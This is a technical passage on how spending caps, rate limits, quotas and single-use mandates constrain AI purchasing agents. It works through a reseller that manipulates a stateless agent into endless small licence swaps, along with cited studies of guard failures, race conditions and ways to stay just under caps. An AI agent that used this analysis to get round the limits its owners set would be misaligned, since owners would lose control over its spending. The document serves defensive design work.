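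Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about purchasing agents in *Compositional Policy Violations*. In their example, a company lets an agent buy office supplies but requires approval for any purchase above $100 and limits spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but together they cost $270. Kurady and colleagues call this a compositional policy violation because each step follows the rule for individual steps, but the sequence breaks the rule for the total. The check on each purchase worked correctly, so making it more accurate would not help, and the company needs a separate check on the running total. The example is invented and doesn't show how often this happens, but the argument does not depend on frequency.

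The time of the check matters too. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager if past losses exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the customer passes. A later one adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check. A wallet would fail in the same way if it checked the quoted price against the limit and then let the seller add fees.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that, like this kind of check, watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules that are broken at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation. Basin et al. (2012) note that rules that depend on the history of access are safety properties. A cumulative cap, which limits total spending over a period, is also a safety property, because it is broken at the first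 payment that takes the total over the limit.

Schneider describes such mechanisms as automata, simple machines that update a stored state after each permitted step. For a cap C, the state is the amount s already spent. When the agent asks to pay x, the enforcement point applies one rule:

**If s + x ≤ C, pay and replace s with s + x. Otherwise, refuse.**

With a daily cap of $20, the agent can make 40 swaps, and the enforcement point blocks the forty-first. The record fits in eleven bits of storage because s, counted in cents, can take only 2,001 values between $0.00 and $20.00.

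Some things an owner might want are not safety properties. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, gives a fixed average running time as an example of a rule such mechanisms cannot enforce. Likewise, an owner might want fees to average no more than $0.30 by the end of the month, but a high average on the third may come down by the thirtieth. The enforcement point could apply a stricter rule, that the average must never exceed $0.30, but it would then refuse a useful $0.50 swap on the first of the month even if nine free ones would follow.

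Schneider describes a similar gap in electronic commerce. A mechanism can stop a paid seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. An enforcement point in a buyer's wallet has even less control, since it can refuse to pay but cannot tell whether a $10 part was worth only $9.50. It limits the total loss from overcharging but cannot detect individual overcharges.

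### Whether the record is just another memory

A running total is a record of the past, so keeping one may look like giving the agent a memory. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly assume that their driver has no external device to keep track for him, and a counter on the dashboard would solve his problem. But a running total differs from the agent's own memory in who controls the record and what happens when it is consulted.

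| | Agent's own notes | Total at the enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The agent, when it decides to | The payment software, at every payment |
| Who reads it | The agent, which must find and interpret it | The payment software, before it pays |
| Who can reset it | The agent, and perhaps others who can influence it | The owner |

An agent with notes may still overlook the relevant entry or believe a reseller's explanation of why this swap is different, and a dishonest counterparty may be able to corrupt the notes. The enforcement point only compares two numbers, so it stops the forty-first swap without any check for circular trades, even if the agent is convinced that the swap is good.

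The objection has some force, because the total contains much less information than a good memory would. It doesn't show what the agent bought, so the enforcement point may refuse a useful purchase after approving forty useless ones. An agent with a reliable memory could refuse the useless purchases and save the money for something better.

If the agent can also read its headroom, the part of the cap it has not yet spent, it can partly make up for its lack of memory. Headroom of $18.50 under a $20 cap means the agent has spent $1.50 since the last reset. Unlike the account balance, headroom does not change when the owner tops up the account. The agent may still draw the wrong conclusion from this figure, but the cap holds even if it does.

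### When the outside record can be trusted

The running total protects the owner only if every payment passes through the enforcement point. Security engineers have required this since James Anderson's 1972 work on the reference monitor, a component that intercepts every relevant action and is protected from tampering by the program it supervises. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep inside it, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. An agent might likewise spend through a second card, a payment method stored with the seller, or a subscription that renews without a new request. It might also give up something other than money, for instance by accepting a licence with a shorter term instead of paying a fee, and a total that counts only dollars would not include that.

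The agent must also be unable to raise the cap, reset the total or change the amounts counted in it. If the agent's login opens the wallet's settings page, a reseller can persuade it to raise the cap, which then depends on the judgement it was meant to replace. Schneider requires that the supervised program be unable to write to the stored state. Kurady and colleagues add that a check should calculate its figures from the original records, since earlier steps may have changed the summaries. For a wallet, this means taking the amount and the payee from the payment itself rather than from the agent's description of it.

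Finally, all copies of an agent must share one record. An owner can run many copies at once, and if ten copies have separate caps of $20, together they can lose $200 a day. Kurady and colleagues point out that multiple accounts or aliases prevent a system from calculating the right total, however complete its records are. A shared total can also fail if copies use it at the same moment. Suppose the copies have spent $19.50 of a shared $20 cap, and two of them each ask to pay $0.50. If the enforcement point reads the total for both requests before updating it, it approves both and the day's spending reaches $20.50. With a hundred simultaneous requests, spending would reach $69.50. The enforcement point must therefore check and update the total in a single step, so that it approves the first request, raises the total to $20.00 and rejects the second.

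## Spending caps: what they bound and what they let through

A per-transaction cap limits the size of each payment, and a cumulative cap limits the total spent over a stated period or over the life of an authorization. Cards from the payments company Stripe have both by default. Under Stripe's *spending controls*, no single charge may exceed $10,000, and a new card may spend at most $500 a day unless its owner sets another limit. The licence agent could run on such a card indefinitely, because it pays $0.50 at a time and $200 a day.

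### One payment or the total

A $5 per-transaction cap does nothing in the licence example, where each swap costs $0.50. The reseller could raise the fee to $5 and, at 400 swaps a day, take $2,000 a day without the cap blocking any of the payments. A $0.49 cap would block the current swaps, but it would also block almost everything else the agent buys, and the reseller could respond by charging $0.49. Per-transaction caps are useful against a single large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point.

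A $60 daily cap stops the agent after 120 swaps, or 40 full circles. If the reseller starts at midnight and makes an offer every 3.6 minutes, the enforcement point blocks the next swap at 7:12 a.m. The day's loss falls from $200 to $60. The next day the agent is as willing to swap as before, so over 30 days the firm loses $1,800 instead of $6,000.

The published experiment closest to the licence example is in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), which tested a guard on a simulated cryptocurrency wallet holding about $1.85 million. The guard checked each transaction before the wallet signed it and refused any that lost more than 3% of the value traded plus $25. The attacker ran a trading pool that paid slightly less than a fair price and led the agent through 20 to 30 swaps, each losing about 1.8%.

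In nine of ten variants, the swaps passed the per-transaction rule. A second rule, which capped the total loss in a session at $5,000, held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. The difference is fairly small because the attack was short. A longer attack would have gained more only against the unguarded wallet. In five of the variants, Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the transactions one at a time, but it prevented none of the attacks.

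Ghosh's budget applies to one session, so an attacker who returns in another session can take up to $5,000 again. A per-session cap can be completely ineffective for a stateless agent. If the reseller opens a new session for every offer, even a cap of $1 per session allows all 400 swaps. The wallet has to total spending over a fixed length of time or over the whole life of the authorization instead.

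### How much a cap allows over time

Suppose a cap allows B dollars per window of length W, and the owner wants to know the most the agent can spend over a period T. With a rolling window, the enforcement point adds up everything the agent has paid in the preceding W before it approves another payment. The owner can divide T into pieces no longer than W, and the agent can spend at most B in each. The number of pieces is T/W rounded up, which the brackets in the formula express:

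**L ≤ B × ⌈T/W⌉**

A $60 cap with a 24-hour rolling window therefore allows $1,800 in 30 days and $120 in 36 hours.

With fixed windows, the total goes back to zero at set times, such as midnight. A period that starts partway through a window can overlap one more window than the first formula counts, and the agent can spend another B in it:

**L ≤ B × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1)**

Suppose the reseller starts at 4:48 p.m. The agent makes 120 swaps by midnight, the total resets, and it makes another 120 by 7:12 the next morning. It has lost $120 in less than 15 hours, while a rolling window would have limited the loss to $60. Over 30 days the extra $60 matters much less, raising the maximum loss from $1,800 to $1,860.

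Stripe's daily spending limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in Los Angeles in winter. An agent there with a $500 daily limit can spend $1,000 in one working day, half before the reset and half after.

Owners can combine caps over several periods. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol that limits agents' spending over rolling 24-hour and seven-day periods and over each calendar month. If the licence firm adds a rolling weekly cap of $200 to its $60 daily cap, the most it can lose in 30 days is $920 (four weeks at $200 and two days at $60). That is about half the earlier figure, and the agent can still spend $60 on a busy day.

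If a cap never resets, the total an agent can spend doesn't grow with time. If the authorization, or the mandate that carries it, allows $60 in total, the reseller can never get more than $60. But somebody has to issue a new authorization when the money runs out. If software does this automatically every month, the firm effectively has a monthly cap.

All these formulas limit how much the agent spends in a window, but not how fast it spends. Wang points out that a burst of payments can use up the whole remaining daily budget within seconds.

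### From approval to settlement

The simple rule for a running total treats a payment as complete once the enforcement point approves it. But payments take time, sometimes fail, and sometimes cost less than the amount approved. The enforcement point therefore needs two figures, the amount already spent (s) and the amount set aside for payments still under way (r). For a cap B, it works as follows.

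1. The agent asks to pay at most x.
2. The enforcement point checks whether s + r + x ≤ B. If so, it reserves the money by adding x to r, and otherwise it refuses. The check and the reservation form one indivisible step.
3. When the payment settles for a final amount y, the enforcement point subtracts x from r and adds y to s.
4. If the payment has definitely failed, the enforcement point releases the reservation by subtracting x from r.

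Suppose the licence agent has spent $58.00 of its $60 cap and three swaps are still under way. Then s is $58.00, r is $1.50 and the headroom is $0.50, enough for one more swap. The total cannot exceed the cap as long as no final charge exceeds its reservation.

Agents can exceed a cap if the software releases money reserved for a payment too early. In an example from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), two agents share a budget for two payments, one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, and after a while the software assumes the payment failed and returns the money to the shared budget. The second agent spends it. Then the first agent's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

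Zhu and Wang conclude that a timeout is never a reason to return money to the budget. Their system keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until it has reliable evidence that the payment went through or never can. Wang uses a similar rule that turns a reservation into a debit once the wallet hands over a signed transaction, because the agent could still send the transaction later.

Switching off the agent may not stop a payment it has already requested. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel firm whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The firm pauses the agent, but the payment may still be waiting at the provider and may complete minutes later. Similarly, if a firm discovers the licence reseller at noon and stops its agent, the day's loss could still rise from s to s + r.

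Nandi and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove when such a firm can be sure that no more payments will follow. The payment service must have stopped accepting new payments, and every earlier payment must have completed or become unable to complete. The proof assumes that all payments go through this service. The project's spending allowances follow the cautious rule about releases. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 trip budget, the $300 stays reserved after the firm withdraws the allowance, because the agent may already have spent it.

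This caution leaves less of the cap available for other purchases. If the reseller left 120 swaps unresolved, they would tie up the whole $60, and the agent could buy nothing else even though the reseller had not yet received any money.

### Token Budgets and runaway computing bills

The best record of agents overspending in practice concerns computing costs. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, collected from public bug reports for 21 agent-building projects. Another 47 entries record missing budget features, requests for them and a few borderline cases.

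In these incidents, agents ran up charges for language model calls that they had requested from the providers. No counterparty exploited an agent, so the catalogue is evidence about how small charges accumulate, not about how often sellers set traps. It also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for complaints about costs.

The largest group of entries, 27 of the 110, involves agents that repeat a failing call, often at a few cents per call. This looks much like the licence example, but without a reseller. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Khan found no case where anyone fixed such a fault before it cost a user money.

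Khan then ran an agent in a retry loop with a cap of two cents, 30 times with each of six tools. Five existing tools exceeded the cap every time, and Khan's own tool never did. Three of the five limited the number of steps or turns, which is only loosely related to cost. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's tool stayed within the cap because it estimated the cost of each call before making it. In a separate test, a four-line counter that made the same estimate also stayed within its cap in all 30 runs.

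Another experiment had three copies of an agent spend at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), but the software had to estimate the cost in advance and used 31. In the faulty version, all three copies read the shared total before any had updated it. In two other versions, a lock made each copy wait while another checked the total and reserved its money. Khan also tried dividing the cap into three separate budgets. The table gives the results for 30 runs of each version.

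| Version | Cap | Calls allowed per run | Units spent per run | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Shared total with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Shared total with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three separate budgets | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate budgets | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

The Rust version with a lock used a shorter prompt that cost only one unit. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. They demonstrate the fault and its remedies but don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

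Staying under the cap prevented some useful work. Two calls at 23 units each would have fitted under a cap of 60, but each call had to reserve 31, so the locked Python version allowed only one. Dividing the 60 units into three budgets of 20 allowed no calls at all, because no copy could reserve 31. Separate budgets let copies spend without consulting one another, but the others can't use money that one copy leaves unspent.

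The price of a model call depends on the length of the answer, so careful software reserves enough money for a long one. Khan's standard estimates were four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.2 and the median 2.5, because a few very high estimates pulled up the mean. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The software returns the excess after each call, but the agent can't spend it until then. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the agent completed 22 tasks and the software refused 18, leaving about a fifth of the money unspent.

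A licence swap has a fixed price, so the wallet can reserve exactly $0.50. Other purchases have an open-ended price, such as a data service that charges by use. If the final bill can exceed the reservation, total spending can exceed the cap. Khan found this weakness with reasoning models, whose providers may charge for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit the software set.

A delay in counting payments can let an agent exceed its cap, just as a missing lock can. Stripe warns that a payment may take up to 30 seconds to appear in its spending totals. This hardly matters at one swap every 3.6 minutes. But if a reseller could complete ten swaps a second, the agent could make another 300 swaps and lose $150 before the card's total included the payment that reached the cap.

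### Losses that stay under the cap

A reseller can avoid triggering the cap by stopping just short of it. At 119 swaps a day, it collects $59.50 and leaves the firm no refused payments to investigate. Over 30 days, it collects only $15 less than a reseller that reaches the cap. After 180 days, the firm has lost $10,710. The reseller can find the cap by continuing until the wallet first refuses a swap.

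Kurady and colleagues compare cumulative caps to the rules against structuring, which is splitting transactions to stay below a regulatory threshold. A cumulative cap similarly stops a seller who splits a $200 charge into 400 small ones, but not one who also keeps the total below the cap. Weekly or yearly caps reduce the amount such a seller can take, but the seller can stay below those too.

Overcharging uses up a cap more slowly than licence swaps do, because only part of each payment is lost. If a fraction f of every payment is waste, a cap of B limits the loss to f × B. When a supplier charges $10.00 for a part worth $9.50, 5% of each payment is wasted, so an agent with a $60 cap can buy six parts and lose $3. A firm that legitimately buys more needs a higher cap, which protects it less. If it needs 400 parts a day, it has to raise the cap to $4,000, which allows $200 of overcharging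 and would also allow an exploiter to take $4,000 for nothing.

Ghosh's guard avoids some of this problem by counting losses instead of spending. It subtracts the value of what the wallet receives from the value of what it pays, excluding payments to approved recipients. The 400 parts would then use up $200 of a loss budget instead of $4,000. But the guard needs a reliable price for everything it counts, and Ghosh assumes that the true price is within 0.5% of the stated one. That may be reasonable for widely traded tokens, but three software licences with different terms have no market price. If the firm takes its prices from the reseller, those prices determine how much loss the guard counts.

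A cap on money does not count losses in other assets. Suppose the reseller replaces its $0.50 fee with five prepaid software credits, which the firm bought for ten cents each. After 400 swaps the firm has lost 2,000 credits worth $200, and the wallet has recorded no spending. Wang's protocol sets a separate limit for each asset and sends any payment in an asset without a limit to a person for review. This caps the loss of credits, but the protocol does not convert assets to a common value, so the limits add up. With daily limits of $60 and 600 credits, the reseller can take $60 in money and $60 worth of credits, or $120 a day.

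Ghosh instead values the assets together and blocks transfers of tokens with no price. The guard doesn't protect assets it doesn't track or anything outside the wallet, such as the remaining term of a licence.

### Honest purchases under the same cap

Legitimate purchases and losing trades count against the same cap. Suppose the licence firm also needs $40 of market data every afternoon. If the reseller starts at midnight, the $60 is gone by 7:12 and the agent can't buy the data. The firm loses $60 plus whatever the data was worth to it, and no spending cap limits the second loss. If the agent had bought the data first, the reseller could have taken only $20. Stripe lets owners apply a limit to chosen categories of merchant, which could keep the two kinds of spending separate if the reseller and the data seller fall into different categories.

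A cap can block transactions even when nobody is exploiting the agent. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each through the guard. In three sessions, normal trading fees and price movements used up the $5,000 loss budget after 23 to 31 transactions, so the guard blocked nine of the 200 transactions.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a daily budget more directly, using simulated payments. An agent requested data from a server, which replied with a price. The agent then paid and received a single-use token to exchange for the data. In the strictest setting, the payment service refused any request above $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100. The other settings were payment without these limits and free access.

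The researchers ran six scenarios twice under each setting. The agent made 20 requests per run in the normal scenario and 15 in the overspending scenario. The other four scenarios involved reused tokens, forged tokens, tokens close to expiry and repeated payment requests. The table shows the reported spending.

| Scenario | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 |
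| Reused tokens | $100 | $100 |
| Forged tokens | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens close to expiry | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $550 | $400 |

The limits kept spending within budget and cut it by 27%, which Uddin and colleagues present as a success. But $100 of the $150 saved came from the normal scenario, where the service refused 20 of 40 honest requests. It refused 10 of 30 in the overspending scenario. The server rejected reused and forged tokens with or without the limits. The paper's overall success rate of 52.8% is hard to interpret because it averages all six scenarios, including the two in which the server was supposed to reject the tokens.

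The normal scenario lost more requests than the overspending one because it contained more requests. The payment service had no information about which requests were useful, so it approved payments in both scenarios until they totalled $100. The licence firm is in the same position at 7:12 in the morning, because the refusal shows only that the agent has spent $60. It would look the same if the agent had bought 120 useful documents at $0.50 each. A cap therefore limits the loss from exploitation but does not detect it. To refuse the swaps and still allow the documents, the enforcement point would need a rule based on something other than the amount spent, such as a quota on licence swaps.

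## Limits on how many trades and how fast

A count quota limits how many transactions of a given kind may succeed, whatever their size. The licence firm could allow ten licence swaps a day and put no quota on documents. The reseller would then collect $5 a day instead of $200, and the agent could still buy 120 useful documents at $0.50 each.

The enforcement point needs one counter for each kind of transaction. It reserves and releases places in the quota as it does money under a spending cap, but it also has to identify which transactions are licence swaps. If it relies on the reseller's description, the reseller can avoid the quota by calling the next swap a "support upgrade". Counting every payment to the same payee is safer.

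A quota can cover a day, a month or the whole life of an authorization. With a lifetime quota of ten swaps, the firm can lose at most $5 at the current fee until someone renews it.

A cooling-off interval sets a minimum time between transactions. If the agent must wait an hour after each swap, it can make at most 25 swaps in 24 hours, one at the start of the period and one at the end of each hour.

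### The token bucket

A rate limit restricts how many transactions an agent can make in a given period. The simplest kind sets a limit per calendar day. Like a spending cap that resets at midnight, it lets an agent use one day's full limit just before the reset and the next day's just after.

Network engineers avoid this with a method called the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a networking textbook, explains it for data packets, but the method works the same way for payments.

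1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r. When the bucket is full, any further tokens are lost.
3. Each transaction uses up one token.
4. If the bucket holds less than one token, the enforcement point refuses the transaction.

In one of the chapter's examples, the bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, while a packet arrives every millisecond. The first packet leaves three tokens, and each later one lowers the level by a net two-thirds of a token. The first five packets pass, but the sixth fails because only two-thirds of a token is available when it arrives.

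The number of transactions N that can pass in a time t has a simple limit:

**N ≤ b + rt**

If a token bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time, an agent can make at most b + rt transactions in any period of length t. Each transaction uses one token, and the agent can use only the tokens in the bucket when the period begins, which number at most b, and the rt that arrive during it.

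Suppose the firm gives licence swaps a bucket of ten tokens that gains one token an hour. The agent can make at most 10 + 24 = 34 swaps in the first day, losing $17, and 24 swaps a day after that. The table compares the limits, assuming the reseller keeps its fee at $0.50.

| Limit on licence swaps | Most swaps in 24 hours | Loss in 24 hours | Loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $200.00 | $6,000.00 |
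| Bucket of 10, one token an hour | 34 | $17.00 | $365.00 |
| Cooling-off interval of one hour | 25 | $12.50 | $360.50 |
| Quota of 10 in any 24 hours | 10 | $5.00 | $150.00 |
| Lifetime quota of 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A cooling-off interval is a token bucket that holds one token. It restricts an honest agent more than a larger bucket does, because an agent that has made no swaps for a week must still wait an hour between its first and second. The larger bucket allows ten swaps in a row and costs the firm at most $4.50 more over a month.

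An owner can also apply two buckets at once, one to limit short bursts and one to limit the long-run rate. If the firm adds a ten-minute wait between swaps to its bucket of ten, the agent needs at least an hour and a half to make its first ten swaps. The firm could still lose about as much in a month, but it would have more time to notice the losses.

As with spending caps, all copies of an agent have to share one record. Ten copies of the licence agent with separate buckets could make 340 swaps on the first day and lose $170.

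Network equipment can also delay excess packets instead of dropping them, which works better for data than for payments. If the wallet queued the reseller's excess swaps, 366 would be waiting after the first day, and the agent would still pay for them later, one an hour. Refusing the swaps would prevent that loss.

### Counting trades or counting money

A quota limits the number of exchanges but not the loss on each. With the same bucket of ten, a reseller that raised its fee to $5 could take $170 on the first day, and one that charged $60 could take $2,040. An owner therefore has to combine a quota with a per-transaction cap. If no payment may exceed m dollars, the loss in a time t is at most

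**L ≤ m × (b + rt)**

Quotas work better than amount caps against small trades. An amount cap has to allow the largest genuine purchase, so it also allows many small ones. Suppose the firm makes one genuine licence change a day, which may cost up to $30. A daily cap of $30 on licence changes would let through 60 of the reseller's $0.50 swaps, while a quota of one change a day would let through only one.

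The reseller could respond by charging $30 for that swap, and the firm would then lose as much as under the amount cap. But an agent that readily pays fifty cents may refuse to pay $30 for the same licence, and the firm is more likely to notice a $30 charge. Large losses are still possible under the quota, but the reseller can no longer build them up from many losses that are each too small to matter.

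### A batch of payments with one permitted correction

If an attacker can't change the amounts, the advantage of a quota can be calculated exactly. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves in advance the original recipient and one alternative for each payment. The agent may correct at most one payment by sending it to its alternative recipient. This allows five plans, one with no correction and four with one correction each.

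The business later chooses one of these plans, but some payments fall due before the payment service can verify which one it chose. In the meantime, an attacker who controls the agent can mix payments from different plans. Each payment has a valid signature, an approved recipient and the correct amount.

Suppose the business has decided to send the payment of 12 to its alternative recipient because the original one is outdated. The payer could cap the total amount that goes to alternative recipients, but the cap must be at least 12 to allow the correct payment. The attacker instead sends the 12 to the outdated recipient and the three payments of 4 to their alternatives. Those three payments total 12, so they fit under the cap, and all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

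With a quota of one alternative payment, the attacker can still send the 12 to its outdated recipient but can redirect only one payment of 4, so the worst total falls to 16. No rule could lower it further without blocking an approved plan, because the attacker's payments exactly match the plan that corrects only the second payment, and the service cannot detect that the business chose a different one.

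Zheng and colleagues prove a general result for corrections that change the recipient but not the amount. Let q be the number of corrections allowed and define three totals:

- H is the total of the q largest payments.
- K is the largest total, no greater than H, that any selection of the remaining payments can reach.
- S is the total of the q largest remaining payments, or of all of them if fewer than q remain.

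The most that can go to the wrong recipients is then

**H + K with the tightest amount cap**

**H + S with a quota of q**

In the worst case, the business has corrected the recipients of the q largest payments and the attacker sends those payments to the outdated recipients, which accounts for H. The attacker then redirects as many of the remaining payments as the control allows. An amount cap allows any number of them totaling at most H, while a quota allows only q. In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4.

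The quota is better whenever K is greater than S, and otherwise the two controls tie. They always tie when all payments are equal, and when the payer allows corrections to none of the payments or to at least half of them. The licence swaps all cost $0.50, so a quota of ten swaps and a $5 cap that covers only swaps allow the same loss. The quota is better once the cap must also cover a larger purchase.

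In the example of 12, 4, 4 and 4, the quota helps as much as it can in a batch of four. Zheng and colleagues prove that when the payer allows corrections to a quarter of the payments, the quota can reduce the worst total by at most one third, as it does here, from 24 to 16.

They then calculated the reduction for batches made from two sets of amounts. One contained 356,613 payments from AMLSim, an IBM simulation of money laundering, and the other contained 1,980 from invented payment scenarios. For each batch size, the table shows how much the quota reduced the worst totals, added up over all batches.

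| Payments in batch | Corrections allowed | AMLSim amounts | Scenario amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 8 | 2 | 14.38% | 8.40% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
| 32 | 8 | 16.71% | 12.18% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |
| 32 | 1 | 2.62% | 0.95% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.32% | 0.58% |

The reductions of 10% to 17% appear only in larger batches where the payer allows many corrections. The researchers also tested 760 payment sequences from the scenarios in their original form, allowing one correction in each. In that test, the quota reduced the worst total by 2.69%, and 474 of the sequences showed no improvement.

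The payment amounts behind these figures are simulated or invented, and the researchers constructed the alternative recipients and the permitted corrections themselves. They describe the study as exploratory because they extended it to more batch sizes and quotas after early results showed small gains. Three of the four researchers work with FluxA, a payments company. The proofs don't depend on the data, but a real business's gains would depend on how its payments vary in size and how often it corrects them.

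### Authorizations that work once

A single-use authorization permits only one payment, so it is a count quota of one. The enforcement point records the authorization's identifier at first use and refuses it afterwards. Without this record, anyone with a copy could use it again.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced by Google, is a standard for purchases by AI agents. An agent pays with a mandate, a signed, machine-readable authorization that states what it may pay, to whom and within what limits. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a paper by researchers at eBay, lists four threats to AP2. An agent or an attacker might submit a mandate twice for the same purchase, perhaps only because a program retries too soon. An attacker might also redirect a mandate to a different merchant or task, misuse one whose details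 have leaked, or copy one from the logs that engineers keep for debugging.

The researchers built a verifier that stands between the agent and the merchant. It checks the mandate's signature and age, and then whether the task, agent, merchant and type of action match those in the mandate. Finally, it looks up the mandate's nonce, a number unique to that mandate. If the nonce is new, the verifier records it in the same step and approves the payment.

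Four versions of the verifier were tested in simulated attacks. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of them. A version that also recorded nonces stopped repeated use for the same purchase but not redirected mandates. A version that matched purchase details without recording nonces stopped redirected mandates but not repeated use. The full verifier stopped every attack and, in a test of 5,000 requests, refused no legitimate ones.

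These rates follow almost directly from the design. A copied mandate has a valid signature and may not have expired, so the baseline could not detect it. The experiment shows that the verifier needs both checks, but not how often such attacks occur or how the verifier would perform with real merchants.

At 10,000 requests a second, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request, although the study's breakdown adds up to 3.72. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds and the nonce record about one. The verifier normally keeps each nonce for only 60 seconds, because the mandate expires within that time. In the tests, the record took up at most about 12 megabytes.

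The baseline reflects AP2 as it stood then. Version 0.2, released on April 28, 2026, according to No Hacks (2026), contains defences against reuse. An owner can sign an open mandate, which sets conditions for a purchase without fixing the details. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent that has presented one must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* places this duty on the agent's side. Payment providers may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A stateless model can't remember which receipts it has received, so ordinary software around it has to keep them. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that this software check each mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

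Single-use mandates would not stop the licence reseller, because it doesn't need to copy a mandate. The agent would choose to make each swap and obtain a new mandate for it, so the verifier would approve all 400 swaps a day, each with a different nonce. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate and using it for a harmful purchase.

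### New authorizations for an old decision

An agent can also repeat a payment without being manipulated. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose owner confirmed one $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and makes the transfer, but the reply gets lost, so it asks again, receives a new token and sends another $500. Neither token was used twice, but the owner's one decision led to two payments. A stateless agent could do the same if its session ended before it recorded the result.

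Xu and colleagues tested how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action succeeded. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions of each, for 10,152 runs. The agents often repeated the same request. Systems that tracked only tokens issued a new token for the repeated request.

Their remedy is to count uses of the owner's decision. The record contains the exact action, the owner's confirmation and the number of uses allowed, b. If the agent asks again, the system finds the existing record instead of creating a new one. Each permitted use passes through three stages:

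1. The system issues the authorization.
2. Before the payment, it marks the use as prepared, so that no other copy of the agent can claim it.
3. After the payment, it marks the use as committed.

If the reply gets lost between the last two stages, the agent may retry only with the same request key, a label that lets the recipient recognise a repeat. The recipient then returns the earlier result instead of taking a second payment. If the recipient ignores the key, the system can still limit how many uses it approves, but it can't guarantee that each leads to only one payment. Uddin and colleagues use the same idea in their payment service, which accepts a retry with the same key and rejects a conflicting duplicate.

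The researchers also built a version that kept the whole record on a server and sent the agent only a reference to it. This version prevented repeats equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, which checked AP2 and three other protocols with a program for proving security properties. Many of the faults appeared only when valid steps combined, for instance through retries, simultaneous sessions or reusable credentials.

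Such a record could stop the licence cycle if the firm confirmed each licence change itself. Suppose the firm confirms one change from A to B. When the agent holds A again and requests the same change, the system finds that the confirmation has already been used and refuses. But a firm that wants its agent to work unattended will probably give it general permission to swap licences. The system can then use the record to enforce a limit on swaps, but the firm still has to choose that limit.

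### Honest bursts and exhausted quotas

Legitimate activity often comes in bursts. Suppose the firm hires 30 people and needs 30 licence changes at nine on Monday morning. With a full bucket of ten tokens and one new token an hour, the agent can make ten changes at once. If it keeps retrying, it makes the last one at five on Tuesday morning. A quiet week beforehand doesn't let it make more changes at once, because the bucket never holds more than ten tokens.

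A larger bucket handles bursts with a smaller increase in the maximum loss than a faster refill. If the firm raises the capacity from 10 to 30, the agent can make all 30 changes at nine o'clock, and its maximum loss to the reseller over 30 days rises from $365 to $375. If the firm instead doubles the refill rate, the maximum loss rises to $725, and the last change still has to wait until seven in the evening.

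An attacker can also use up a quota to block honest trades. The reseller makes an offer every 3.6 minutes, so once the bucket is empty, the reseller takes each new token within 3.6 minutes of its arrival. A useful licence change succeeds only if the agent requests it in that gap, which covers at most 6% of each hour. The reseller earns money while doing this and may also keep the firm from switching to a competitor's better licence. Zheng and colleagues note the same weakness in their quota, which leaves room for every approved plan only if the attacker hasn't already used it.

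Single-use mandates have a similar problem. If an attacker copies a mandate and submits it before the agent does, the verifier approves the attacker's request and refuses the agent's as a repeat.

Separate quotas for each seller would stop the reseller from using up swaps meant for others. But the total allowed would then grow with the number of sellers, and ten sellers with a bucket each could make 340 swaps with the agent on the first day. A reseller that can open accounts under new names would get a full bucket with each one, unless the firm decides in advance which payees the agent may deal with.

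## Allowlists: limiting whom and what the agent may trade with

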